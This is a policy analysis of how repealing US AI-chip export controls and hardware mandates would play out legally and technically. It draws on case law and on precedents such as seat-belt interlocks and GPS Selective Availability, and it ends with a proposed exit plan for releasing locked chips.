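In March, Eastland (2026) reported in *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* that the department had dropped a draft replacement, which would again have required American approval for chip exports anywhere. In May, BIS issued guidance confirming that the older controls still covered Chinese-owned companies outside China. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the guidance also meant that, "until further notice", genuine data-centre operators did not have to stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of chips they already had.

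BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule when it took effect on 19 November 2026, and confirmed that nobody had ever enforced the rule. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the country tiers and the control on model weights among the parts that BIS removed. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its control over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, both of which the Diffusion Rule had introduced.

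Congress or a court could reverse even this rescission. If Congress passed a resolution disapproving the November document, the Congressional Review Act would treat the document as never having taken effect, which would presumably restore the Diffusion Rule. This is unlikely, because President Trump would have to sign the resolution or Congress would have to override his veto. A court could also restore the rule by striking down the whole document, though it would more probably strike down only the parts it found unlawful.

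The Diffusion Rule governed chip shipments and did not require limits built into the chips, so chipmakers had nothing to remove. If it had required a firmware limit, they would have spent 18 months deciding whether to sign an update removing it while the published regulations still prohibited doing so.

### Penalties for what happened before repeal

Under the old common law, repealing a statute ended every unfinished prosecution under it. Congress reversed this in 1871 with the general savings statute, now section 109 of title 1 of the US Code. Under that section, a repeal does not "release or extinguish any penalty, forfeiture, or liability incurred" under the old law unless the repealing Act expressly does so. The same applies when a temporary statute expires.

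Section 109 preserves a repealed law only for punishing violations committed before the repeal. If Congress passed and later repealed the Chip Security Act, an owner who had disabled a required location check before the repeal could still face a penalty, but one who disabled it afterward could not, at least under that Act. The location service's records would probably show when the check was disabled.

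Courts have occasionally declined to apply the savings statute. In *Hamm v. City of Rock Hill* (1964), the Supreme Court threw out convictions for sit-ins at lunch counters because the Civil Rights Act had since made the protesters' conduct a right. Chip owners might try a similar argument if Congress gave them a positive right to remove a control. A bare repeal would give that argument little support.

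Most chip controls are agency regulations, and section 109 mentions only statutes. Violations committed before a regulation is withdrawn can usually still be punished, however, because the statute that makes them an offense remains in force. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), the government accused a company of conspiring to sell machine guns to Bolivia during an arms embargo. President Roosevelt had proclaimed the embargo under a resolution of Congress and had lifted it before the indictment. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution because lifting the embargo had not repealed the resolution that made breaking it a crime. In *United States v. Hark* (1944), the Court also allowed the prosecution of meat dealers accused of violating a wartime price regulation that officials later revoked.

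If BIS withdraws a chip rule but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which today's rules are issued, stays in force, the government can still pursue earlier violations, generally for five years. Read strictly, this includes shipments that broke the Diffusion Rule between May 2025 and November 2026. But in 1973, in a pollution case against the Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corporation, the Supreme Court held that a defendant could argue that the government's regulations had misled it. A company that relied on a public promise of non-enforcement would have a strong defence of that kind.

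### Licences already granted and chips that left illegally

An export licence can carry conditions that last long after shipment. The January 2026 policy on H200s, for example, set requirements on customer checks, remote access and testing, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Under section 750.7(i) of the US export regulations, exporters and foreign buyers are no longer bound by a licence's conditions once the same goods could be exported without a licence. This is the closest thing in American export law to an automatic release, since buyers don't have to apply for it. Exporters and buyers remain liable for earlier violations.

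Withdrawing a rule releases people from promises but doesn't change the chip, so removing a firmware limit would still require a signed update from the maker. The release applies only if no other rule requires a licence. Regulators can control a chip because of its performance, destination, buyer or use, so when one rule is withdrawn, another often still applies. An H200 in China, for example, needs a licence on several of these grounds.

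Repealing a rule doesn't make earlier illegal exports lawful. General Prohibition Ten in the export regulations forbids anyone to buy, use, store, service or dispose of an item, among other things, if they know a violation has occurred in connection with it. On a plain reading, an engineer who installed new firmware on a chip they knew had been smuggled could still break the law after a repeal, although BIS can give permission on request. The May 2026 reprieve for data centres covered several of the same activities, which suggests that BIS had this prohibition in mind.

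Removing the controls from a chip lawfully held abroad might also require an export licence, because export controls cover software as well as hardware. If Washington repealed a firmware mandate but kept its performance limits for China, an update that took a chip in Shanghai above those limits would give its owner a product that the maker couldn't ship there without a licence. It is uncertain whether BIS would treat sending the update as a controlled export, so a careful maker would ask before signing it.

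### The remote-access rule

The November 2026 rule applies to chips that have already left the United States. For years, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could rent them from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. BIS had advised in earlier guidance on cloud services, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that export rules did not cover providing computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

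The new section 744.24 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that it provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or one of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China. The limit is an aggregate total processing performance of 12 million, added up over all the chips concerned. At 15,832 per chip:

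12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96, so 758 H100s or H200s exceed it

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares this figure with the 26.9 million a year that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive without a licence. The older figure measured chips shipped, while the new one measures the computing power that restricted companies can reach.

A data centre in Malaysia with 1,000 H200s can rent 750 of them to a Chinese-owned company and stay under the limit, with a total of about 11.9 million. If it rents the company 800, the total rises to about 12.7 million and it needs a licence, although no chip has moved, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. WilmerHale points out that the duty falls on whoever holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Operators already above the limit when the rule appeared have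 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also describes a 30-day grace period for certain shipments already on their way.

Since October 2023, an older BIS rule has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's explanation that this phrase has always covered a data centre where such a company is the main remote user, taking more than half of the computing power. BIS advised companies that had read the rule more narrowly to report their own violations, so companies that thought they had complied could still be liable under it after the newer rule was withdrawn. The National Law Review article calls this a retroactive ban, while BIS regards it as a clarification.

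The legal basis for the remote-access limit is open to challenge. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. WilmerHale reads that support as a sign that BIS thought it needed the new law. If a court agreed that BIS needed it, the court could strike down the limit, and operators would have to work out which of their promises to suppliers no longer applied.

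The rule also gives data centres a reason to keep monitoring software that no other law requires. An exporter must obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, and if the operator can't or won't provide enough, the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. After a repeal, an operator in Malaysia might well keep a location agent it was free to uninstall, because usage records would help to satisfy the next supplier.

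### Contracts, warranties and software licences

Nvidia's location checks for neoclouds are one private duty that would outlast a repeal. In other agreements, whether a duty survives usually depends on the wording. A buyer's promise to "comply with applicable export laws" requires less once those laws are narrowed or repealed, but a promise to do something specific lasts until the contract ends or the seller agrees to a change.

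A change of law mainly excuses a party from a contract when it makes performance illegal or impracticable, whereas repeal only makes the buyer's performance unnecessary. The buyer could argue that both parties signed only because of the mandate and that the contract's purpose is now gone, but courts seldom accept this argument, which is called frustration of purpose.

Nvidia already restricts computing by contract, though no government asked it to. Since the end of 2017, the licence for its GeForce gaming-card drivers has barred their use in data centres except for blockchain work. Chip makers can enforce such terms through the software that owners need, and they can refuse warranty repairs on chips whose firmware an owner has altered. American law limits some warranty conditions on consumer products, but data-centre processors aren't consumer products.

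Resale weakens contractual duties. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a company gives up its patent rights in an item when it sells it, whatever restrictions it puts in the sales contract. The company can sue the first buyer for breaking the contract, but it can't use its patents against later buyers. A second-hand owner of an AI chip would therefore not be bound by the original sales contract, but could still be bound by the licence for the chip's driver software.

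### Whether owners may break a leftover lock

If the maker won't sign new firmware, an owner might try to defeat the chip's security. The obstacle is section 1201 of title 17, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which Congress passed mainly to stop people copying films, music and software. Section 1201 doesn't depend on whether a government ever required the lock, so repealing a chip mandate would not change it.

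Section 1201 forbids two things that matter here:

- bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work
- supplying tools whose main purpose is to bypass such a measure

A measure controls access if, in ordinary operation, a user needs information or a process authorised by the copyright owner to access the work. Bypassing includes deactivating or removing the measure without the owner's authority. Computing speed isn't a copyrighted work, but firmware is, so a maker could argue that the chip's signature check controls access to the firmware.

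In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), the Federal Circuit held that section 1201 covers only access reasonably related to the rights that copyright protects. Chamberlain made garage-door openers with a security code that changed at each use, and Skylink sold a universal remote control that bypassed it. Chamberlain argued that Skylink was giving people unauthorised access to the software in the opener. The court found that homeowners were entitled to run the software in a product they had bought, and that opening the door infringed no copyright. By this reasoning, an owner who lifted a chip's speed limit would probably not violate section 1201, provided that doing so didn't involve unlawful copying.

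The same court applied the idea to data-centre equipment a year later, in *Storage Technology v. Custom Hardware Engineering*. An independent repair firm had bypassed a password to reach maintenance messages on a customer's tape-storage machines, and the court found that the manufacturer was unlikely to win. Tape-storage machines are closer to AI chips than garage doors are, but the repair firm wanted diagnostic information and wasn't trying to make the machines faster.

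In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), Lexmark's printers accepted only toner cartridges whose chips passed an electronic check, and Static Control sold a chip that passed it. The Sixth Circuit held that the check controlled whether the printer would work but didn't control access to its software, because anyone who owned the printer could read that software straight from its memory. A signature on AI chip firmware is similar, since it proves who approved a file but doesn't hide the contents. If the maker also encrypts the firmware, the comparison is much weaker.

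The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore Nvidia's headquarters, refused to follow *Chamberlain*. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned Glider, a program sold by MDY that played the online game *World of Warcraft* automatically while the player was away. Blizzard, the game's maker, used a program called Warden to detect and block such software. The court held that section 1201 can forbid bypassing an access control even if nobody infringes copyright as a result. It found MDY liable for bypassing the control on the live game, but not over the game's code, which players could already read on their own disks.

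A chipmaker suing in California would cite *MDY*. Its claim would be strongest against an owner who unlocked encrypted firmware to change it, and weakest against one who left the firmware alone and interfered with the circuit that enforced the speed limit, because that circuit protects performance, not a copyrighted work. I know of no ruling on whether section 1201 covers a compute limit.

The legal risk is large enough to deter a careful company. A court can award $200 to $2,500 in damages for each act of circumvention. If it counted every chip separately, an owner of 10,000 would face $2 million to $25 million. That is well below the $150 million of computing power recovered in the earlier example of 10,000 half-speed chips, but the maker could also ask for an injunction. Wilful violation for commercial gain is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence.

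Owners can ask for an exemption. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, decides which kinds of work people may unlock for lawful uses. The current exemptions run until October 2027 and cover things like phones, cars and medical devices, but none covers AI chips. In the 2024 round, repair advocates asked for an exemption that would have included business computing equipment, but the Librarian granted it only for commercial food-preparation machines, such as soft-serve machines.

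An exemption might not help much. It lets the owner break the lock but doesn't let anyone sell the tool for doing so, and few owners could defeat a modern chip's security without outside help. An exemption can also lapse, as the one for unlocking newly bought phones did after the Librarian of Congress declined to renew it in 2012. Congress had to restore it in 2014.

### When another country keeps the control

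An American repeal has no effect on another government's law, even if that government copied the American rule. Chipmaking machines are a similar case. From late 2023, ASML needed American licences to send some of its older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, to certain Chinese factories. In September 2024, the Dutch government began requiring its own licences for the same models. If the United States dropped its restrictions, ASML would still need a Dutch licence.

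There are fewer examples for AI chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions a plan in Malaysia to make data centres report their chip imports and power use, but nothing suggests that Malaysia intends to put a control in the chips. The November rule gives other governments a motive to go further, because BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export controls. A government that passed its own location mandate to satisfy Washington would have to repeal it separately from the US rule.

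If the United States ended a location mandate and Malaysia kept one, a chip maker such as Nvidia would have to decide what to put in its firmware. It could maintain two signed versions and try to make sure that each chip ran the right one, even after resale across the border. Or it could ship one version everywhere with the location code included, which would be cheaper but would leave American owners with a control their own government had abolished. Owners who tried to remove the code themselves would also need to check local law on digital locks, because the European Union and many other places have their own versions of section 1201, and an American exemption doesn't apply there.

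## What a repeal must release, switch off and delete

Legislators can write a repeal that covers devices people already own, if they plan for them in time. Congress did this in 1974, when it ended a rule that had kept drivers from starting their cars until they fastened their seat belts. In 2000 President Clinton ended a limit on the accuracy of millions of satellite-navigation receivers overnight, without anyone having to modify them. AI chips would be harder to release, because most owners can't remove a firmware lock and no single transmitter controls all the chips.

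### Cars that would not start

In 1972 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American car-safety rules, let manufacturers meet its crash-protection standard with a seat-belt interlock until automatic systems such as airbags were ready. The interlock stopped the engine from starting if anyone in the front seat had not buckled up. According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2013), most 1974 models had one.

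The interlock worked, though less well over time. An NHTSA-funded study found that 3–6% of people in 1973 models wore belts. In 1974 models, the rate was 64% in February but fell to 41% in November, partly because of mechanical faults and partly because drivers learned to get around the device. Only 54% of the owners interviewed said they had not defeated it.

Owners could legally disconnect the interlock even before the repeal, because NHTSA's authority ended with a car's first sale. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter to Missouri's car dealers, NHTSA lawyer Dyson (1973) explained that a new car needed a working interlock only when the dealer sold it. In February 1974 NHTSA (1974) supported a bill to stop dealers and garages from disabling any required safety equipment, while leaving owners free to do so.

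Congress combined such a ban with the repeal in the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*. The Act gave NHTSA 60 days to amend its standard and barred it from requiring interlocks, or accepting them as a way to comply, in future. It also prohibited manufacturers, dealers and garages from knowingly disabling safety devices. Without an exemption, manufacturers could have left interlocks out of new cars, but owners of existing cars could not have paid a garage to disconnect theirs. The Act therefore exempted interlocks and continuous buzzers from the ban.

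NHTSA deleted the requirement on 29 October, two days after the Act became law, but the exemption took effect only on 26 December. Until then, the older law effectively kept dealers from disconnecting the interlock in an unsold car. Dyson (1975), in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a reply to the US Army in Europe, set out who could do what from that date:

| Who | Interlock and continuous buzzer | Other required safety devices |
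|---|---|---|
| Owner, after the sale | May disconnect | May disconnect |
| Dealer or garage, after the sale | May disconnect | May not, except during a repair |
| Dealer, before the sale | Only if the first buyer asks | May not |

The warning light and the newer eight-second buzzer counted as other devices, so garages had to leave them alone.

Congress did not order anyone to remove the interlocks. The same Act made manufacturers write to owners about safety defects and fix them for free on cars up to eight years old, but it didn't treat the interlock as a defect, so owners had to find out about their new right and arrange the work themselves. This was a small burden, because a mechanic could disconnect the device without the manufacturer's approval. Permission alone would help the owner of an AI chip much less if only the maker could sign the chip's firmware.

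Carmakers could still fit interlocks, as NHTSA told a Massachusetts official in 1975, but they had little reason to annoy their customers. In 2012 Congress let the agency resume accepting interlocks as a way to comply, but still did not let it require them. The same law deleted the exemption for disabling interlocks (U.S. Code, 2023), which made sense because a manufacturer might now rely on one to meet the standard. BMW asked to use an interlock this way, but NHTSA refused in 2013, partly because the company had not explained how it would stop owners from defeating the device.

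### Ending the GPS error overnight

From March 1990 the United States deliberately made the public Global Positioning System (GPS) signal less accurate, a practice known as Selective Availability. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the time and orbital data that several satellites broadcast. The satellites shifted their clock signals and altered their orbital data, which caused errors of around 100 metres in civilian receivers. The alterations followed a code, so authorised military users could remove them. *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government briefing from 2000, adds that the errors varied in a way that kept users from quickly averaging them out.

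On 1 May 2000 President Clinton ordered an end to Selective Availability, the deliberate degrading of civilian GPS signals. Via Satellite's *President Ends GPS Selective Availability* (2000) reported that civilian receivers should be accurate to within 12 metres 95% of the time, down from 100 metres, and to within six metres half of the time. The change from 100 to 12 metres would shrink the area in which a user might be by a factor of (100 ÷ 12)², or about 69. The government's GPS website gave a more cautious figure of 10–20 metres or better.

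The American military could end the limit for every receiver because the limit was in the satellites' signal and the military controlled all the satellites. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on that website, the whole constellation changed at the same time and existing receivers needed no modification. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) put the number of users at more than four million and compared the order to being able to "press a button and make something you already own worth more".

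The order did nothing about the speed and altitude cut-offs described earlier, which were in each receiver's own firmware.

The military lifted the GPS limit by no longer adding errors to the satellites' signal, but chips that need an operating licence would lock if the licensing office stopped work.

A 1996 presidential directive stated the intention to end the deliberate GPS error by 2006 and required a yearly report on its use, starting in 2000. Clinton acted on the first report and ended the error six years before the deadline.

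GPS satellites could still degrade the civilian signal after the government stopped doing so in May 2000. The military had set the deliberate error to zero once before, in September 1990, and restored it ten months later. Six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government announced that it had not resumed degrading the signal and still did not intend to. It issued another public assurance in March 2003, during the Iraq war.

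In September 2007 President Bush accepted the Defense Department's recommendation to stop buying GPS satellites that could degrade the signal, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2007). The department acknowledged that this would not materially improve accuracy. *DoD to Stop Using SA Enabled GPS* reported that the aim was to remove "a source of uncertainty" for civilian users. The first satellite of the new generation, GPS III, launched in December 2018, more than 18 years after Clinton's order.

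### Exit plans in the chip proposals

The main proposals for controls on AI chips focus much more on starting a scheme than on ending one. In its January 2024 report, CNAS recommends a federal working group, research funding, prizes for finding security flaws and talks with allies, but no procedure for ending a mandate. It also suggests rewarding chip companies that add security features with promises about future exports, such as not extending export controls to new countries. If a later government repealed the export controls, the reward would lose its value, and the companies would have less reason to maintain the features. O'Gara and colleagues' list of open questions about operating licences includes what to measure, how much work each licence should allow and who should issue them, but not how to close a licensing scheme.

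RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls after someone first demonstrates it, giving more and more actors a reason to acquire it. A control that works in its first year may therefore do little by its fifth, which is a reason to review controls regularly. But the model is about who gets access to a capability, and a government that dropped a control after such a review would still have to deal with the chips already in use.

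Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, observed in 2024 that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from using governed chips widely, according to Gomes. Buyers might worry less if the law guaranteed a way to remove the switch. In a 2024 paper, Heim, Sastry and others advise governments to review periodically which computing technologies they control, but ending controls on a chip model wouldn't unlock the chips already sold.

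The closest work from IAPS, by Onni Aarne with Petrie, is on chips that several governments control together. It is mainly about disputes between rival states, and a national legislature repealing its own law raises different problems.

Gomes calls for sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Gomes also proposes that chips check in regularly with an oversight body and lose some of their capabilities if they fail to do so. If the law expired and the body closed, every chip would miss its next check-in and lose those capabilities, even though the law no longer applied.

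### Eight decisions for 100,000 chips

An invented example shows what an exit plan would need. Suppose Congress repeals a law that put location software and operating licences on 100,000 chips. The licences follow Petrie's 2024 firmware design, so each chip needs a new one about every 7.7 days. The chips are in five situations:

- 70,000 are in American data centres with internet connections.
- 20,000 are in foreign data centres with internet connections.
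- 6,000 are in data centres that keep their machines offline.
- 3,000 are switched off in warehouses or with resellers.
- 1,000 are in China, where smugglers took them in breach of export rules that are still in force.

The repealing law would have to settle eight matters, and the order matters because each depends on the ones before it:

| Decision | A workable answer for this fleet |
|---|---|
| Which chips and functions the release covers | All lawfully held chips; the licence check and the location software, but not the signature check on firmware |
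| Who may order release | The Commerce Department, once the repeal is final |
| Who signs the release firmware, by when and at whose cost | The chipmaker, within 180 days, at public expense |
| What happens to keys, licence servers and data | Servers close after the last appeal, then officials destroy the keys and delete the records |
| How owners confirm release | They restart a chip without a licence and check its firmware against a published hash |
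| How the release reaches chips abroad or offline | A public download that also works from a storage device |
| How diverted chips stay restricted | The release firmware refuses to start on listed chips |
| Who supplies security fixes afterwards | The chipmaker, for at least five years |

The 1974 Act shows why the law has to name functions as well as products. It let garages disconnect a continuous buzzer but not an eight-second one. On an AI chip, the licence check and location software should go, but the signature check should stay because it keeps out malicious firmware. The security module in CNAS's design would also block a chip whose firmware was out of date, so if the law removed only the licence requirement, a chip could still stop working when its maker stopped issuing updates.

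The Commerce Department should order a permanent release only once the repeal is final, meaning that the appeals have ended or the rescission has taken effect. If a court strikes the rule down and the government appeals, or officials merely announce that they won't enforce it, the licensing office can keep signing licences automatically. Owners can then use their chips freely, and the government can restore the control if the appeal succeeds.

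The maker then needs time to write and test the firmware. Petrie estimated three to six months for adding a licence check, so 180 days should be enough to take one out. Meanwhile the office would have to issue about 13,000 licences a day, or 2.3 million in total:

99,000 chips × 180 ÷ 7.7 ≈ 2.3 million

If the office closed on the day of repeal instead, about 13,000 chips would halt in the first 24 hours. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per chip, one idle day for the whole fleet would cost $4.8 million. The release firmware would cost only $50 a chip even if the total were $5 million, which is a generous assumption. Public funding seems fair because the government imposed the control, and it would also leave the maker no excuse for delaying the release or charging owners for it.

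The maker might still refuse, or might have gone out of business. Lawmakers could prepare for this by requiring every maker to deposit a signed release version with a trusted third party when it first ships a chip with a control. The deposit would go out of date each time the maker raised the chip's rollback counter, so every new version with the limit would need a matching version without it. Anyone who stole the deposited file could remove the limit from every chip it fitted.

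Closing the licensing system too early is the most dangerous mistake. The office should destroy its signing key only when no lawful chip depends on it. The 3,000 chips in storage needn't delay that step, because the licence check in Petrie's design is part of the firmware. An owner could probably install the release firmware on a locked chip even after it had spent years in a warehouse. Publishing the key instead would also unlock the smuggled chips.

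The office should not delete its location records immediately, because it needs them to find the owners and tell them about the release. It could then erase the records of lawful chips, say a year after the repeal. It would have to keep records that prosecutors need for earlier violations until the cases ended or the time limit for bringing them ran out.

Owners can check the release themselves. In Petrie's design a chip loses its unused allowance when it powers off, so an owner can delete the stored licences, restart the machine and try to run a program. A chip that still has an active check will refuse within minutes. A data centre wouldn't need to test every chip. If 1% of its chips still had the check, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

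1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This test can't distinguish firmware with the licence check removed from firmware with the check switched off. Attestation can confirm that the chip is running the file the maker published, but an independent reviewer would also have to read the source code and confirm that it produces that file.

Foreign chips need the same file, though sending it abroad might require an export licence unless the repealing law exempts it. Some foreign owners may also have to keep the location software under local law or a contract. For the 6,000 offline chips, the office could sign a stock of licences before the release is ready. Each chip would need 24 licences to run for 180 days and 12 more to cover 12 restarts. The whole group would need 216,000 small files, which would easily fit on one memory stick. Chips that have almost used up the spare fuses in which they record licences should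 get fewer licences that each allow more use.

Any release file sent to 99,000 lawful chips will eventually reach the 1,000 smuggled ones. The maker could include a list of the smuggled chips' device numbers in the release firmware and block it from starting on them. Those chips would be left with the old firmware, which needs licences that nobody issues any more. Lawful chips would carry the short list but no licence check. The maker would have to keep the list in every later version, or the next security fix would free the smuggled chips.

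The list would contain mistakes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes how hard it is to know who is using chips in China, since buyers can redirect them after import and shell companies can hide the real user. Suppose officials correctly list 800 of the 1,000 smuggled chips and wrongly list 0.5% of the lawful ones, or 495. Then 38% of the listed chips would be lawful. Their owners would need a quick appeal, and licences until the appeal was decided, so the licence servers would have to stay open past day 180.

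After the release, owners still depend on the maker for security fixes. A five-year duty to provide them would cover most of a chip's likely working life, and the law should forbid the maker from restoring the old check in a later version. The release firmware should also raise the rollback counter so that nobody can reinstall a version with the check. It would be safer to wait a month or two before raising it, because owners may need to go back if the new version has a serious fault.

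### Removing a control or leaving it dormant

A government could also leave the licence check in the firmware and stop using it. Supporters of this approach worry mainly about how long it would take to restore a control that had been removed. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the stock of chips without such mechanisms grows while developers are still working on the mechanisms. CNAS estimates that a government that removed its controls and then faced a dangerous new AI capability might need 18 months to four years to develop them again. If the controls had been left dormant, the government could have them back in use within days.

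Removal is also harder to reverse for some owners than for others. Suppose a later government wanted to require licences again on all 99,000 released chips. American data centres would probably install the new firmware because the law required it. A foreign owner who expected trouble from Washington could keep the firmware that needs no licence, and nobody could force an update on a chip kept offline. The release would therefore be close to permanent for the owners a government would most want to restrict.

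The best argument for making release difficult is that a careless president, or one under pressure from companies that sell or buy chips, could release the whole fleet with one order that no successor could fully undo. Congress could first require a waiting period, a vote or several officials' signatures. Gomes, drawing on a proposal by Sastry and colleagues, wants several parties to sign before anyone can activate a restriction, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to arm them. A government could apply the same rule to release.

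Opponents of dormant controls worry more about governments that want to use them. Gomes cites a 2024 warning by the researcher Jai Vipra that effective hardware controls would let governments monitor and shut down computing they found inconvenient, including ordinary business activity. Surveillance technologies also tend to spread beyond their first purpose. A government could restart a dormant control in secret or on a weak legal pretext, whereas restoring a removed control would at least require new firmware that owners could examine and perhaps refuse. If release is difficult, owners can also be stuck with restrictions that no longer serve a purpose.

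Both sides can find support in the history of GPS. The United States kept the ability to degrade the signal for years after 2000 and didn't use it, even during two wars. But it had to keep reassuring users, and it eventually decided their doubts were reason enough to give the ability up. This was easier because the military had developed ways to deny GPS to an enemy in one region without affecting the rest of the world. Governments have no equivalent for AI chips, since they can't jam a chip in a foreign data centre.

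The case for leaving the control dormant on old chips for long is weak because, at recent growth rates, chips sold before a repeal make up only about 6% of the world's computing power after three years. Restarting the control on them would then achieve little, yet each owner would still risk a shutdown for as long as the chip was in use. A possible emergency is a stronger reason to have the control in new chips, but Congress ought to debate openly whether makers should keep building it in, instead of letting it continue because they reuse old designs.

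A reasonable compromise would be to keep the licence check dormant for two years after the repeal, with its key split among several independent holders, and then remove it unless Congress voted otherwise. Leaving location software dormant does less harm because it can't stop a chip, but if it were removed, a government could put it back in a few months. There is little reason to keep either for more than two years.

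### Expiry dates in the law and in the chip

An expiry clause makes lawmakers decide whether a control is still worth having. It also gives the chip maker a known date by which to write and test the release firmware. For operating licences, the clause should require the maker to deliver that firmware at least 180 days before the law expires. The June text of the Chip Security Act contains no such clause.

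The usual objection to an expiry date is that laws can lapse because legislators are busy or deadlocked, without anyone having decided against them. An opponent of the control would only have to delay the vote. The 1996 GPS directive avoided this problem by combining a target date with yearly reports, so that the president had to consider the evidence and decide. For a chip control, Congress could require a report a year before expiry and guarantee a vote on renewal.

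The licence requirement could also expire on a date built into the chip, but smugglers could then wait for that date. If it were five years after sale, chips at least that old would make up only about 1% of the world's computing power at recent growth rates, or up to about 13% if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year and stayed there. But Sytsma's point about falling costs applies here too, because better algorithms would let a five-year-old chip do more than it could when it was new. An expiry date that seems harmless based on computing power alone could therefore come too early for the most dangerous uses.

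Lawmakers couldn't reliably extend the chip's date afterwards, because an unwilling owner would refuse the update. The chip's date should therefore be later than the law's expiry date, for example five years from sale for a law that lasts three. If officials acted when the law lapsed, owners would get the release firmware immediately. If everyone forgot, the chips would stop working until their own date arrived.

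With a meter like Petrie's, which counts working cycles, a locked chip would never reach its expiry date and would stay locked permanently. It would need a clock that kept running while the chip was idle, and a battery that lasted at least five years.
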